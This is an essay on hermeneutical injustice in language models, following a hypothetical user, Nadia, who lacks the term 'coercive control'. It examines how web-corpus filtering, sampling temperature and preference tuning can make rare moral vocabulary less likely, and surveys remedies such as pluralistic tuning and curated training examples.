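Even if a model passed all four tests, its words might not refer to anything. In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, a 2026 workshop paper, Dogkas argues that its moral words do not. On this view, a model manipulates symbols according to their statistical relations and has no causal contact with justice or cruelty, so it cannot track moral facts. Dogkas then borrows from expressivism, the theory that someone who calls an act wrong is voicing disapproval rather than describing a property of the act. Dogkas holds that a model, unlike a person, has no attitudes of its own to voice, and that its output expresses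 a compressed average of the attitudes in its training text. Dogkas calls this "mechanical expressivism".

The two parts of this view don't fit together well. If expressivists are right, human moral words don't refer to independent moral properties either, so only the chatbot's lack of attitudes, not its failure to refer, can distinguish it from Nadia's sister.

The claim about causal contact can also be disputed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his linguistic community could tell. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have similarly argued that a language model's words may refer, because the text it learned from is connected by its history to the things people were writing about. The main question is whether learning from a community's text is enough for a model's words to refer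 to what the community's words refer to, or whether a speaker must also intend to use words as the community does.

Nadia does not need the dispute resolved, because if "coercive control" appears on her screen at the right moment, she can look it up, and the words will refer when she says them to a solicitor. The dispute matters more to whether a model could be a knower, and therefore to who is to blame when it fails her.

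### The inheritance argument

Why expect models to fail in ways that follow old inequalities? Most of the published accounts rely, with differences of emphasis, on an argument with four premises:

1. Societies developed their shared concepts while some groups had little say.
2. Training corpora record usage in proportion to who writes and what developers keep.
3. Training makes models reproduce that usage.
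4. People rely on models to interpret their experience.

The conclusion is that models pass the old gaps on to their users and give them more weight.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies Fricker's claim about unequal participation, but it is unclear how much of the damage remains. "Sexual harassment" began as a campaigners' phrase and is now an ordinary legal term, so a history of exclusion does not prove that a gap exists today. Anyone who alleges a gap has to say which concept is missing and from whose vocabulary.

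The strongest objection is that models are also trained on minority sources. Fricker's collective resource included only the vocabulary that different groups shared, while a corpus collected from the web comes closer to combining all their vocabularies. It includes disability blogs, trans forums and Black feminist scholarship that the official who dealt with Carmita Wood would probably never have read. Wendy Sanford had to find the right group of women before she could understand her depression, but a model's training data already includes much of what such groups wrote.

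This is a very good reply to the claim that models don't know minority concepts, but a weaker reply to claims about which concepts they use. A few thousand documents may be enough for a model to explain a term, but in an ordinary answer it may still use alternatives that appear in millions. Training also can't teach a model what people never wrote down or what developers filtered out.

The claim that training reproduces usage needs qualifying, because a model's predictions depend on the text it is continuing. If Nadia writes the way people write on a survivors' forum, the model will probably continue with something like the replies on that forum. Dogkas's description of a model as expressing the average attitude omits this dependence on context.

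But context does not help everyone equally. Someone who lacks the concept is likely to describe her life in terms that don't fit it. Nadia might write that her husband is a worrier and that she keeps letting him down. This sounds like a letter to an advice column, and the model may continue in the same terms. If so, the people who most need the missing concept are the least likely to write a prompt that elicits it. Preference tuning could correct this or make it worse.

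A sceptic about reliance may say that users know chatbots make mistakes and can ask someone else. Mollema replies that doubt needs grounds, which users often lack, and that users come to trust chatbots because they get easy questions right, such as what the capital of France is. He adds that most people prefer a quick, tidy answer to a long, vague one. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how often people believe what a chatbot tells them about their own lives. Nadia's reliance on the chatbot, for example, depends a lot on whether she can still telephone her sister.

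Even if all four premises are true, they support only the first half of the conclusion, that gaps pass from text to users. The claim that models give the gaps more weight needs further support. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) offer two reasons in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. A model reaches a huge audience, and because it seems objective, people may believe it over the person whose experience is in question. *Pressing Matters* adds that language models make style and content more uniform, which reduces what José Medina calls "epistemic friction", the kind of disagreement that exposes gaps in standard views. For example, ten neighbours would probably interpret Nadia's experience in different ways, and one might get it right, while ten users of the same chatbot may get much the same mistake.

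Isolation is another possible reason. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling depletes the resources people need to interpret certain experiences. A similar worry applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Farley's students discovered a pattern because they heard one another's stories, but many women could describe the same kind of husband to the same chatbot without learning about one another.

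A chatbot's answers have to be compared with what people would otherwise have consulted. A chatbot that talks about communication problems is worse than a well-informed friend, but it could be better than the husband's own explanation. The inheritance argument gives good reason to look for failures of choice, but it does not show that models have made things worse overall.

### Where the published accounts locate the gap

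Kay and colleagues describe four forms of epistemic injustice involving generative AI. Two are about credibility and occur when models repeat prejudiced claims from their training text or when people use models to fabricate new ones. The other two are hermeneutical. In generative hermeneutical ignorance, a model lacks the cultural or contextual understanding to represent a group's experience and so erases or distorts it. In generative hermeneutical access injustice, the system gives some people worse access to information because of who they are or what language they speak.

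Their example of ignorance comes from the early days of image generators. In March 2023 a blogger wrote about Midjourney pictures of a time traveller taking group selfies in different periods. Japanese warriors and Native Americans beamed at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors grinned beside Aztec warriors. In terms of the four tests, this is mainly a failure of choice, because the program produced a modern American smile when nothing in the scene called for one.

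Mollema, restating an idea from Kay and colleagues, gives the better explanation of such failures, that the training data contained too little from the cultures that models get wrong. Kay and colleagues explain the failures partly by the fact that models have no bodies and no cultural history. But a model lacks these for American culture as much as for Aztec culture, and Midjourney still managed the American smile.

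Their main example of access injustice is also historical. Researchers asked GPT-3.5, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, about deaths in particular air strikes. It gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew for Israeli strikes, and lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants. This is serious, but the worse-served users already had the concept of a civilian death and lacked a reliable number. The example better fits what Fricker calls distributive injustice, an unfair share of an epistemic good such as information. A clearer case of hermeneutical access injustice would be a chatbot that offered English speakers the concept of "coercive control" and gave everyone else marriage advice.

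Mollema keeps both categories and adds a third, generative hermeneutical erasure, which concerns how long use of such systems affects people. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that some convictions have to stay fixed, like hinges, so that people can question other things. A community can use a concept in this way. If people take the concept of "sexual harassment" for granted, for example, they can argue about whether a given manager did it. Mollema fears that models trained mostly on Western text will present Western concepts as neutral, and that people elsewhere who use these models for schooling and everyday questions will gradually stop relying on their own concepts. He compares this to "epistemicide", Boaventura de Sousa Santos's word for the destruction of a people's ways of knowing.

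One reply is that cultures share many concepts. Drivers everywhere, for example, know what an "E" on the fuel gauge means. Mollema accepts this but argues that training reinforces shared concepts because they are statistically common, so the losses fall on rare and local ones. That seems right about which concepts are at risk, but it doesn't show that they are being lost. To show that, someone would have to follow speakers over several years and find that they use a concept less because they use chatbots. Mollema has no evidence of this kind.

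In one of his examples, reporters asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was. It replied that it could not answer and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. Ai Weiwei is world-famous, so the rarity of his name in text is unlikely to explain this reply. The mechanism here looks more like an imposed taboo, which a developer could remove without collecting new documents.

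In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, De Proost and Pozzi (2023) argue that a psychotherapy chatbot requires a patient's experience to fit the categories encoded in the system, and that anything outside its "vocabulary" goes unacknowledged. The patient then fails to make sense of that experience, and a human therapist who takes over later may fail too. They call the system's position an unwarranted hermeneutical privilege, because its categories determine which experiences are acknowledged.

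Their description fits older chatbots with predetermined replies much better than current language models, which can discuss almost anything a patient types. Karim was one of these older chatbots, launched in 2016 by the start-up X2AI to support Syrian refugees in Lebanon. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (Pozzi and De Proost, 2025) describes it as a version of a chatbot for Americans with anxiety or mild depression. The company tested it on only 60 people, mostly men and boys, and hired Syrians to translate it into the Damascus dialect. The translation may not have adapted the chatbot's Western ideas about therapy. But Pozzi and De Proost infer this cultural mismatch from the design and from general work on culture and mental illness, and do not document a refugee whom Karim misunderstood.

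Two of their points still apply to current systems. A clinic may use a fluent model to fill in an intake form with twelve boxes, which only moves the limited vocabulary from the chatbot to the form. They also warn of participatory injustice, in which someone is excluded from participating in an inquiry and serves at most as a source of information. A chatbot could give Nadia the right term without involving her in working out whether it was right.

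The accounts therefore predict different failures. Mollema expects models to explain a rare concept but not choose it, while De Proost and Pozzi mainly expect them not to recognize an experience. Dogkas makes the strongest claim, that minority perspectives become "structurally unrepresentable" in a model and that fine-tuning cannot repair this. Mollema's Akan example suggests that models can explain such concepts, which would be impossible if Dogkas's claim were literally true. Further training could build on a concept that a model can already define. Kay and colleagues are more optimistic about training that preserves diverse voices, and think models might even help people articulate new experiences.

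### Who commits the wrong?

A model that is not a knower can still contribute to hermeneutical injustice. Fricker thought this kind of injustice has no perpetrator. A benefits form without a box for harassment could contribute to it in the same way. Mollema calls AI systems "quasi-knowers" because they process information for purposes such as inquiry, but he denies that they genuinely choose or comprehend. Blaming a quasi-knower would be pointless, so if anyone is to blame, it must be a person or an organization.

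Kay and colleagues say that people who build AI may be less likely to notice hermeneutical failures, or to correct them when shown evidence. They connect this with Pohlhaus's idea of wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give the more specific example of designers who refuse to extend a dataset despite evidence that it systematically misrepresents people.

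A workable threshold may be whether a developer has received a clear report of a failure and could reasonably fix it. A developer who meets both conditions is choosing to leave the failure in place, while one who has never heard of it may be careless or unlucky. Refusing to add data is not always culpable, however, since the affected community may not want a company to collect its stories.

Organizations that deploy a model are responsible for how they rely on its output. Suppose a benefits agency uses a chatbot to summarize claims, and the chatbot records a claimant's reasons for leaving her job as "personal". The developer may be responsible for the poor summary, but the agency decided whether the claimant sees it, whether she can correct it, and whether a human reads her own words before rejecting her claim.

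A gap in a model's concepts may also involve no wrongdoer and no injustice, as when the model cannot describe an illness that researchers have only just identified. But if the description is missing because doctors dismissed the women who reported the symptoms, the gap is unjust, even though the developer did nothing to create it. The concept is then missing from the text because of how society is structured, and the developer should be judged by what it did after finding out.

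### Pain without a missing concept

*Hermeneutic harm* differs from hermeneutical injustice, despite the similar name. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, define it as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of events in one's life. An AI system can cause it even without biased training data, faulty design or misuse.

Their explanation comes from psychology. People have general expectations about how the world works and how others should treat them. When an event conflicts with these expectations, people either reinterpret the event or revise the expectations. The harm arises when neither works and the tension persists. It is usually secondary to another harm, as when someone is traumatized by a mugging.

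In one of their invented scenarios, an AI system turns down a small business owner's strong loan application. The bank sends her an enormous data file that she isn't sure how to open. Its technical staff then go through some of the model's weightings with her, but cannot say how particular parts of her application affected the result. In another version, a bank manager invites her in, uses her documents to explain the refusal, and suggests other forms of credit. She can then make sense of what happened, although she still has no loan.

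Explainable AI, which tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, might provide some of what the manager provides, but it would not help in every case. Rebera and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because it calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up. The pedestrian could know exactly why the car hit them and still be unable to accept being the object of such a calculation.

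The business owner already has the relevant concepts, since she knows what a loan is and what unfairness is. She needs information and some respect. Rebera and colleagues therefore think that hermeneutic harm is plausibly not a form of hermeneutical injustice, although it may be a response to unresolved epistemic injustice.

Hermeneutical injustice can also occur with little hermeneutic harm. Rebera and colleagues hold that a coherent and lasting account can be enough for making sense of things, and that its truth is of secondary importance. Louisa, the delicatessen worker at the 1975 speak-out, told herself that the job made her uptight. If that explanation satisfied her, she suffered little hermeneutic harm, yet her case is a good example of hermeneutical injustice. Similarly, a chatbot might comfort Nadia by telling her that her husband checks the mileage because he worries about her,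 but her relief would not be evidence that the chatbot had the right concept.

### Putting numbers on a deficit

In 2026 two groups with overlapping members tried to express hermeneutical injustice mathematically. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi define an epistemic deficit as the absolute difference between an ideal condition and the actual one, or Δ = |ideal − actual|. For hermeneutical injustice, the ideal is full access to the collective interpretive resources, and the actual condition is a particular person's access. They then use inequality measures from economics to measure how such goods are distributed across a population.

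Suppose a platform shows twelve explanations of coercive control to four women in Nadia's position. If each woman sees three, the Gini index, a standard measure of concentration, is 0. If three women see four each and the last sees none, the index is 0.25. The Hoover index, the share of the total that would have to be redistributed for each woman to see the same number, is also 0.25. Tracking both figures over time would show whether the platform is leaving some users further behind, even if it treats groups equally on average.

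The method can detect unequal access to concepts that already exist, but it does not capture Fricker's central case, in which nobody has the concept. A concept that nobody has is not among the collective resources, so nobody's access to those resources falls short. On this measure, Wood's deficit in 1974, as Fricker tells the story, would be zero. The Gini index would be undefined, because it divides by the average, which is zero if the platform has no explanations to show. The framework separately measures hermeneutical marginalization as restricted participation in making meanings, which is closer to what went wrong for Wood. Quaresmini and colleagues say that their quantities are proxies and do not capture all of the wrong.

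The other paper, *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026), is about advertising. It distinguishes hermeneutical deprivation, when relevant content never reaches an audience, from hermeneutical distortion, when repeated narrow or sensational messages mislead it. In its model, each user has a probability ρ of understanding an advertisement. Showing the advertisement has a cost of −θρ + ω(1 − ρ), where θ is the reward if the user understands it and ω is the penalty if the user does not. Withholding it has a fixed cost, ξ.

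In two of the paper's four simulated scenarios, ω is 0.01 and ξ is 0.2. An advertisement that nobody understands is then penalized a twentieth as much as one that nobody sees, so on this measure showing more is always better. Distortion can count for more only if someone raises ω, and the paper leaves the proper values to future experiments. According to the paper, a platform probably could not observe ρ directly either.

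Their fairness criterion has a more basic problem. Equality of hermeneutical opportunity requires that, among the users who would understand the advertisement, the same share in each group sees it. A campaign could show the advertisement to everyone in two equally large groups, yet only 10 per cent of one group might understand it, compared with 90 per cent of the other. It would meet the criterion, because everyone who would understand the advertisement sees it, and it would also meet their other requirement, equal exposure. The campaign would therefore count as hermeneutically fair, although 90 per cent of one group did not understand the advertisement.

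Without fairness constraints, the simulated platform underserved the disadvantaged group, in some scenarios by more than ten percentage points of exposure. Adding a constraint reduced the platform's overall utility by at most a couple of per cent. But the researchers chose the groups' average levels of understanding, 0.4 and 0.7 in the main results, so these figures show how the parts of the model interact but don't describe any real audience.

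Neither framework yet measures whether a chatbot has a moral concept. To adapt them, researchers would need to choose a quantity to put into the formulas, such as a score from one of the four tests. The explanation test is the easiest to score and probably the least informative. The choice test is more informative, but someone has to judge which description fits. *Computational hermeneutics* (2026) proposes that evaluations of generative AI be repeated, include people, and measure cultural context as well as the model's output. In Nadia's case, researchers could show the chatbot's replies to people who have lived under similar rules, ask which reply describes their situation, and ask again when the model changes.

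## What training does to rare moral vocabulary

A language model that can define "coercive control" may still not use the term when Nadia describes her husband's behavior. Whether it does depends on which pages its developers kept in the training data, how often those pages used the term for situations like hers, and which responses raters later rewarded. Each of these stages can make the model less likely to use a rare moral term, although raters' feedback can also make it more likely.

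### What filters remove

Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of what the archive contains. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an early and widely used dataset made from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. Its makers removed every page that contained any word from a list originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. The list included "sex", so a page explaining how federal judges in the 1970s refused to treat harassment as sex discrimination would not have made it into C4.

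*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares versions of C4 with and without the list. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, holding 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Using a classifier that predicts a text's dialect, the researchers estimated that the list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English.

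The exact percentages may be unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of African American Language to check texts that the same classifier had picked out of C4. Even among the texts it was surest about, they found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The annotators also thought that 51 per cent of the filtered C4 texts that did have such features were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, so a model may learn a group's words partly from marketing.

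Word lists are still in use, but developers now rely heavily on classifiers that score a page's quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers filtered 252.6 billion web pages. They blocked web addresses known for spam or adult content, then dropped pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English. These steps removed 84.6 per cent of the pages. After deleting duplicates, they scored the rest with a classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples included simple explanations from a question-and-answer forum and two collections of chatbot conversations. The developers sorted pages into twenty tiers by score and repeated the better tiers more often in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes repeating pages according to their tier.

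A charity's leaflet about abuse probably looks more like those good examples than a survivor's late-night forum post does. Deas and colleagues found a similar pattern for dialect, with 13 of 16 automated filters more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

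Some of this loss might be justified if quality filters reliably removed harmful text, but at least one does not. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a filter that kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69.3 per cent of those that other methods had classed as harmful.

Filters meant to catch harm can also catch descriptions of it, because people who describe a wrong often have to use its vocabulary. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list used for C4 flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5 per cent for cisgender people. It flagged 61.4 per cent of those that mentioned women and 47.3 per cent for men. The comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these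 figures don't show what share of all such sentences the list would remove. A different list, of racial and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure overstates how often filters are wrong in general. In 16 cases the students wanted to keep a sentence because it was first-person testimony about hatred.

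In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. One toxicity classifier, which developers have used to filter pretraining text, flagged 7.8 per cent of them, and another flagged 31.2 per cent. Some of the worst-scoring terms were drag slang, such as "throw shade", rather than reclaimed slurs.

### Why prediction keeps a rare word and generation drops it

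Suppose that "coercive control" survives filtering. Of the people who describe a marriage like Nadia's in the remaining text, 2 per cent go on to use the term and 98 per cent write "jealousy". During pretraining, the model pays a penalty of −log q each time, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If p(w) is the true share of each continuation w, the average penalty is

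−Σ p(w) log q(w).

The average loss is lowest when q(w) equals p(w) for every continuation. In the example, a model that gives the term its true probability of 2 per cent has an average loss of 0.098 (using natural logarithms). The loss rises to 0.139 if the model gives the term 0.1 per cent, and to 0.149 if it gives 10 per cent. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to reproduce the usage in its text, including the rare usage.

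The term "coercive control" can disappear when the model writes a reply. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, every user who tells Nadia's story will read "jealousy", even though the model gives "coercive control" a probability of 2 per cent. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about two users in a hundred will read "coercive control". Many systems use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which reduces 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

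The probability a model learns to give a term depends on how often the term appears in a particular context. "Coercive control" may make up a tiny part of the whole corpus, but after the words "lawyers call this pattern of monitoring and isolation" it could be by far the likeliest continuation. A model that gave it a low probability there would incur a large training loss. This is why a large model can retain a rare word if writers use it in clear contexts, such as definitions, court judgments and leaflets, and why models can often define terms they seldom use.

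A smaller model may not have room for rare moral vocabulary. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) analyses a learner with limited capacity. In the simplest case, where every fact appears with the same frequency p, each extra bit of capacity lowers the expected penalty by p until the learner has stored everything. So if some facts are rarer than others, a learner without enough room for all of them does best to store the common ones and leave out the rare ones. As the paper's title suggests, knowledge can also appear abruptly, once the mix of data passes a threshold.

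Experiments on factual questions consistently show that repetition in the training data matters. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question and found both a correlation and a causal link between that count and accuracy. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of that time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem. Moral terms are probably easier to learn than the trivia in such tests, because a model can get a good deal of the meaning of "coercive control" from its two words but can't work out someone's birth year from their name.

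What a model learns in one dialect may not carry over well to another. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) took reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English and calculated how training on each version would change a model's parameters. The changes for two versions of the same problem were less alike than those for two unrelated Standard American English texts, even though, in a separate check on other texts, a model that compares meanings rated matched pairs as very similar. Splitting the text into single letters, to rule out the way models divide words as the cause, did not remove the accuracy gap between the dialects. The problems covered mathematics, logic and planning, but if moral terms behave the same way, a model might learn a term from Black women's posts and tend to use it only with people who write like them.

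### How tuning can bury a term or rescue it

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a reward r and that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 80 per cent of raters choose A, the rewards must differ by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Developers then adjust the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from what it did before. The ideal solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to

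original probability × exp(reward/β),

where β sets how strongly the procedure holds the model to its original behaviour. A low β lets the rewards change more.

Suppose Nadia's message leads to one of two answers. Before training, the answer that uses "coercive control" has a probability of 5 per cent and the one about trust has 95 per cent. If raters prefer one answer 80 per cent of the time, training with β = 0.5 multiplies its odds by (0.8/0.2)², or 16. The probability of the "coercive control" answer falls to 0.3 per cent if raters prefer the answer about trust, and rises to 46 per cent if they prefer the rarer one.

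| β | Share if 80% of raters prefer the common answer | Share if 80% prefer the rare term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 93% |

If the raters split evenly, the share stays at 5 per cent, so tuning does not inherently suppress rare words. Its effect depends on the raters and on β. But because the rare term starts out less likely, a simple majority may not be enough to put it ahead. With β = 0.5, more than 81 per cent of raters have to prefer it before it becomes the likelier answer.

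The formula also shows how damage at an earlier stage limits what tuning can do. If filtering had left the term with an original probability of 0.01 per cent, the same 80 per cent preference would raise it only to 0.16 per cent. Raters would also rarely get to express that preference, because they can do so only when exactly one of the model's two answers to Nadia's message uses the term. That happens in 9.5 per cent of comparisons if the term's probability is 5 per cent, but in only 0.02 per cent if its probability is 0.01 per cent. Developers can write answers that use the term and add them to the comparisons, provided they know which term is missing.

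### What raters' choices leave out

Raters disagree, and the data usually don't record why. For example, one rater may have lived with a controlling husband, while another may have been wrongly accused of controlling his wife. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices of such raters ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives.

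This can defeat an answer that most raters think is best. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to Nadia: that this is coercive control, that the couple has a problem with trust, and that her husband is anxious. Fifty-five raters rank them in that order. The other forty-five rank trust first, anxiety second and coercive control last, because they think coercive control is too serious a charge to make after hearing one side of the story. The coercive control answer wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two, for a total of 1.10. The trust answer wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with coercive control and all of its comparisons with anxiety, for a total of 1.45. The trust answer gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last.

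The forty-five may have a point, since a chatbot that diagnoses abuse from one message will sometimes be wrong. A Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone can accept. That is often sensible for a product with many users, but it is a poor rule for moral terms that name a wrong, because someone nearly always objects to them.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. If nine raters in ten slightly prefer the gentler wording and the tenth thinks the right term would have saved her years, the data contain only a nine-to-one vote. With β = 0.5, training on that vote cuts the term's share from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

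Some raters may choose the common answer simply because it sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers a pretrained model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. They call this typicality bias, and it can be written as an extra reward of α times the logarithm of the original probability. The tuned model then raises every original probability to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In Nadia's case, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, familiarity alone would lead about two-thirds of raters to choose the answer about trust, and the rare term would fall from 5 to 1.2 per cent. Collecting more ratings does not help, because it only measures the same bias more precisely.

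Tuned models seem to give less varied answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment that followed models through each stage of training. Training on examples of good replies preserved variety, but preference tuning reduced it. After preference tuning, all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing for between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Many of those questions have one right answer, so this is less alarming than it sounds. It would be worse if a model did the same with Nadia's question, where several answers may be partly true.

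*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, however, found that fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that diversity is first lost during data collection and that models then amplify the loss. That order fits the arithmetic above, in which tuning multiplied the probability left by earlier stages.

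### Tests on dialect, disability and queer slang

Recent tests mostly measure how models handle a group's language in general, and few cover its moral terms. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices. The study used rules to translate 1,843 test items from White Mainstream English into African American Language. On the translated items, the reward models were on average 4 percentage points worse at picking the answer people had preferred, and all 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream versions.

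The results were different for 2,365 pairs written by people. Six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The machine translations may have sounded awkward, which would explain part of the penalty. But the human-written texts were not answers to requests, so this comparison doesn't reflect normal use either. Yang likewise found that reward models scored isolated words from African American Vernacular English higher than words from Standard American English, while the penalties on full texts varied with the task and the model. Training on raters' choices therefore may not suppress every minority term, and developers would have to test the terms they care about.

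For one kind of reward model this is fairly easy. Some developers skip the separate scoring model and tune the language model directly on the choices. Mire and colleagues scored answers from such models by dividing the tuned model's probability for an answer by the original model's and taking the logarithm. In the example where Nadia's rare term fell from 5 to 0.3 per cent, the score is about −2.7 for the answer with the term and slightly above zero for the answer about trust. An auditor with access to both versions of a model could run the same comparison on a list of moral terms to find which ones tuning had made less likely.

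*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared how disabled people in India and language models from India and the West explained what was ableist, or prejudiced against disabled people, in online comments. The Indian participants strongly disliked pity but welcomed plain offers of help, and some connected particular comments with caste, class or the treatment of women. The models' explanations largely missed these points. The gap was in the use of "pity" as a criticism, and counting words in a corpus would not have revealed it because the word itself is common. The comparison does not show which stage of training caused the gap.

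Veloso and colleagues tested small models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. All of them predicted queer slang less well when it came from non-binary people or drag performers. They also predicted slang associated with African-American and Latine communities less well than slang with no ethnic label. The mixtures that produced the best predictions of the slang also tended to produce models with more prejudice against queer people, though the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. This may be because outsiders, some of them hostile, wrote much of the text containing such words. When the researchers trained one small model further on their own examples, which were harmless and often by queer people, its measured prejudice fell. More text containing a group's words therefore does not always benefit the group, and it matters who wrote the text.

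### Can a user get the term back?

A good reply to much of this is that the model can still discuss coercive control fluently when someone asks about it, even if tuning has left the term in only 0.3 per cent of its answers to Nadia's message.

Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, provide the clearest evidence for this. They asked four models to define queer slang and checked by hand 200 of the definitions from two of them. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70 per cent of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64 per cent. Both models often gave the everyday meaning of a word such as "bear". When the researchers told the models that the term was queer slang and added a sentence that used it, Claude got every definition right, and Llama got 90 per cent right and the rest partly right. The models inferred some of these meanings from the sentence, including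 that of "lesbotorium", which neither could define from the term alone.

Nadia can't prompt for the term like this because she lacks the word that Denitto and Savoldi supplied. *Pressing Matters* argues that a model is unlikely to represent hermeneutical gaps unless someone explicitly prompts it to. Repeating her question would not help much. At 0.3 per cent, she would have to ask the chatbot about 210 times for an even chance of reading "coercive control" once. At the original 5 per cent, she would have to ask 14 times.

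She could, however, ask for several possible explanations without knowing what any of them is called. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and the probability of each. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for many answers worked about as well, or better. On a set of simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, covered 48 per cent of the possibilities with its first ten answers and 93 per cent with its first hundred.

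Interpretations of a marriage are harder to list than answers to simple questions, and someone in distress is unlikely to want to read a hundred of them. Still, asking for several interpretations weakens the claim that a user must already know the term, since she only has to suspect that the first answer is not the only one. A developer can remove even that requirement by instructing the chatbot to offer more than one explanation whenever someone asks why another person treats them badly.

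### Tuning for more than one answer

Developers can also change the tuning itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods that aim to preserve variety. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid answers to the same request. DivPO selects rare answers from the high-quality ones and keeps them in the training data. Other methods give extra weight to unusual answers or reward novelty directly.

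The survey presents these methods as aids to creativity, and they may be less useful for moral terms. DivPO favours a rare answer only if it has been rated high-quality. If raters see "coercive control" as an overreaction, and they or the reward model that imitates them give an answer a low score for using it, DivPO will not favour that answer, however rare it is.

A pluralistic method would treat disagreement among raters as information. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that developers can see where raters are divided. Developers might then tune the model to give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 20 per cent of raters prefer the answer with the rare term, the tuned model would give it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent under the standard formula.

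But it would be strange to give Nadia only a one-in-five chance of hearing the right word. It would probably be better if every answer said that some people would see a problem of trust and others coercive control, and explained how to tell the two apart. A view's popularity among raters also doesn't make it true. Some raters would no doubt tell Nadia that she provoked him, and a pluralistic developer would still have to decide whether to include that view in the model's answers.

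A more direct approach is to write good answers that use the term and train the model on them. This may take relatively few examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* mentions that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. If so few stories can produce this habit, a few thousand well-chosen replies might teach a model to recognize a controlling husband. The training could also lead the model to call husbands controlling when they are not, so the examples would have to include marriages that only superficially resemble controlling ones.

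### Model-written text in the next corpus

Text written by a tuned model may end up in the training data of later models. Dodge and colleagues found machine-written text in C4 before chatbots were common. Google's patent search, which machine-translates foreign patents into English, contributed more text to the corpus than any other website. They expected the proportion of machine-written text to grow. Quality filters could speed this up, because a classifier trained on chatbot conversations, like the one for *Olmo 3*, is likely to give high scores to pages that read like them.

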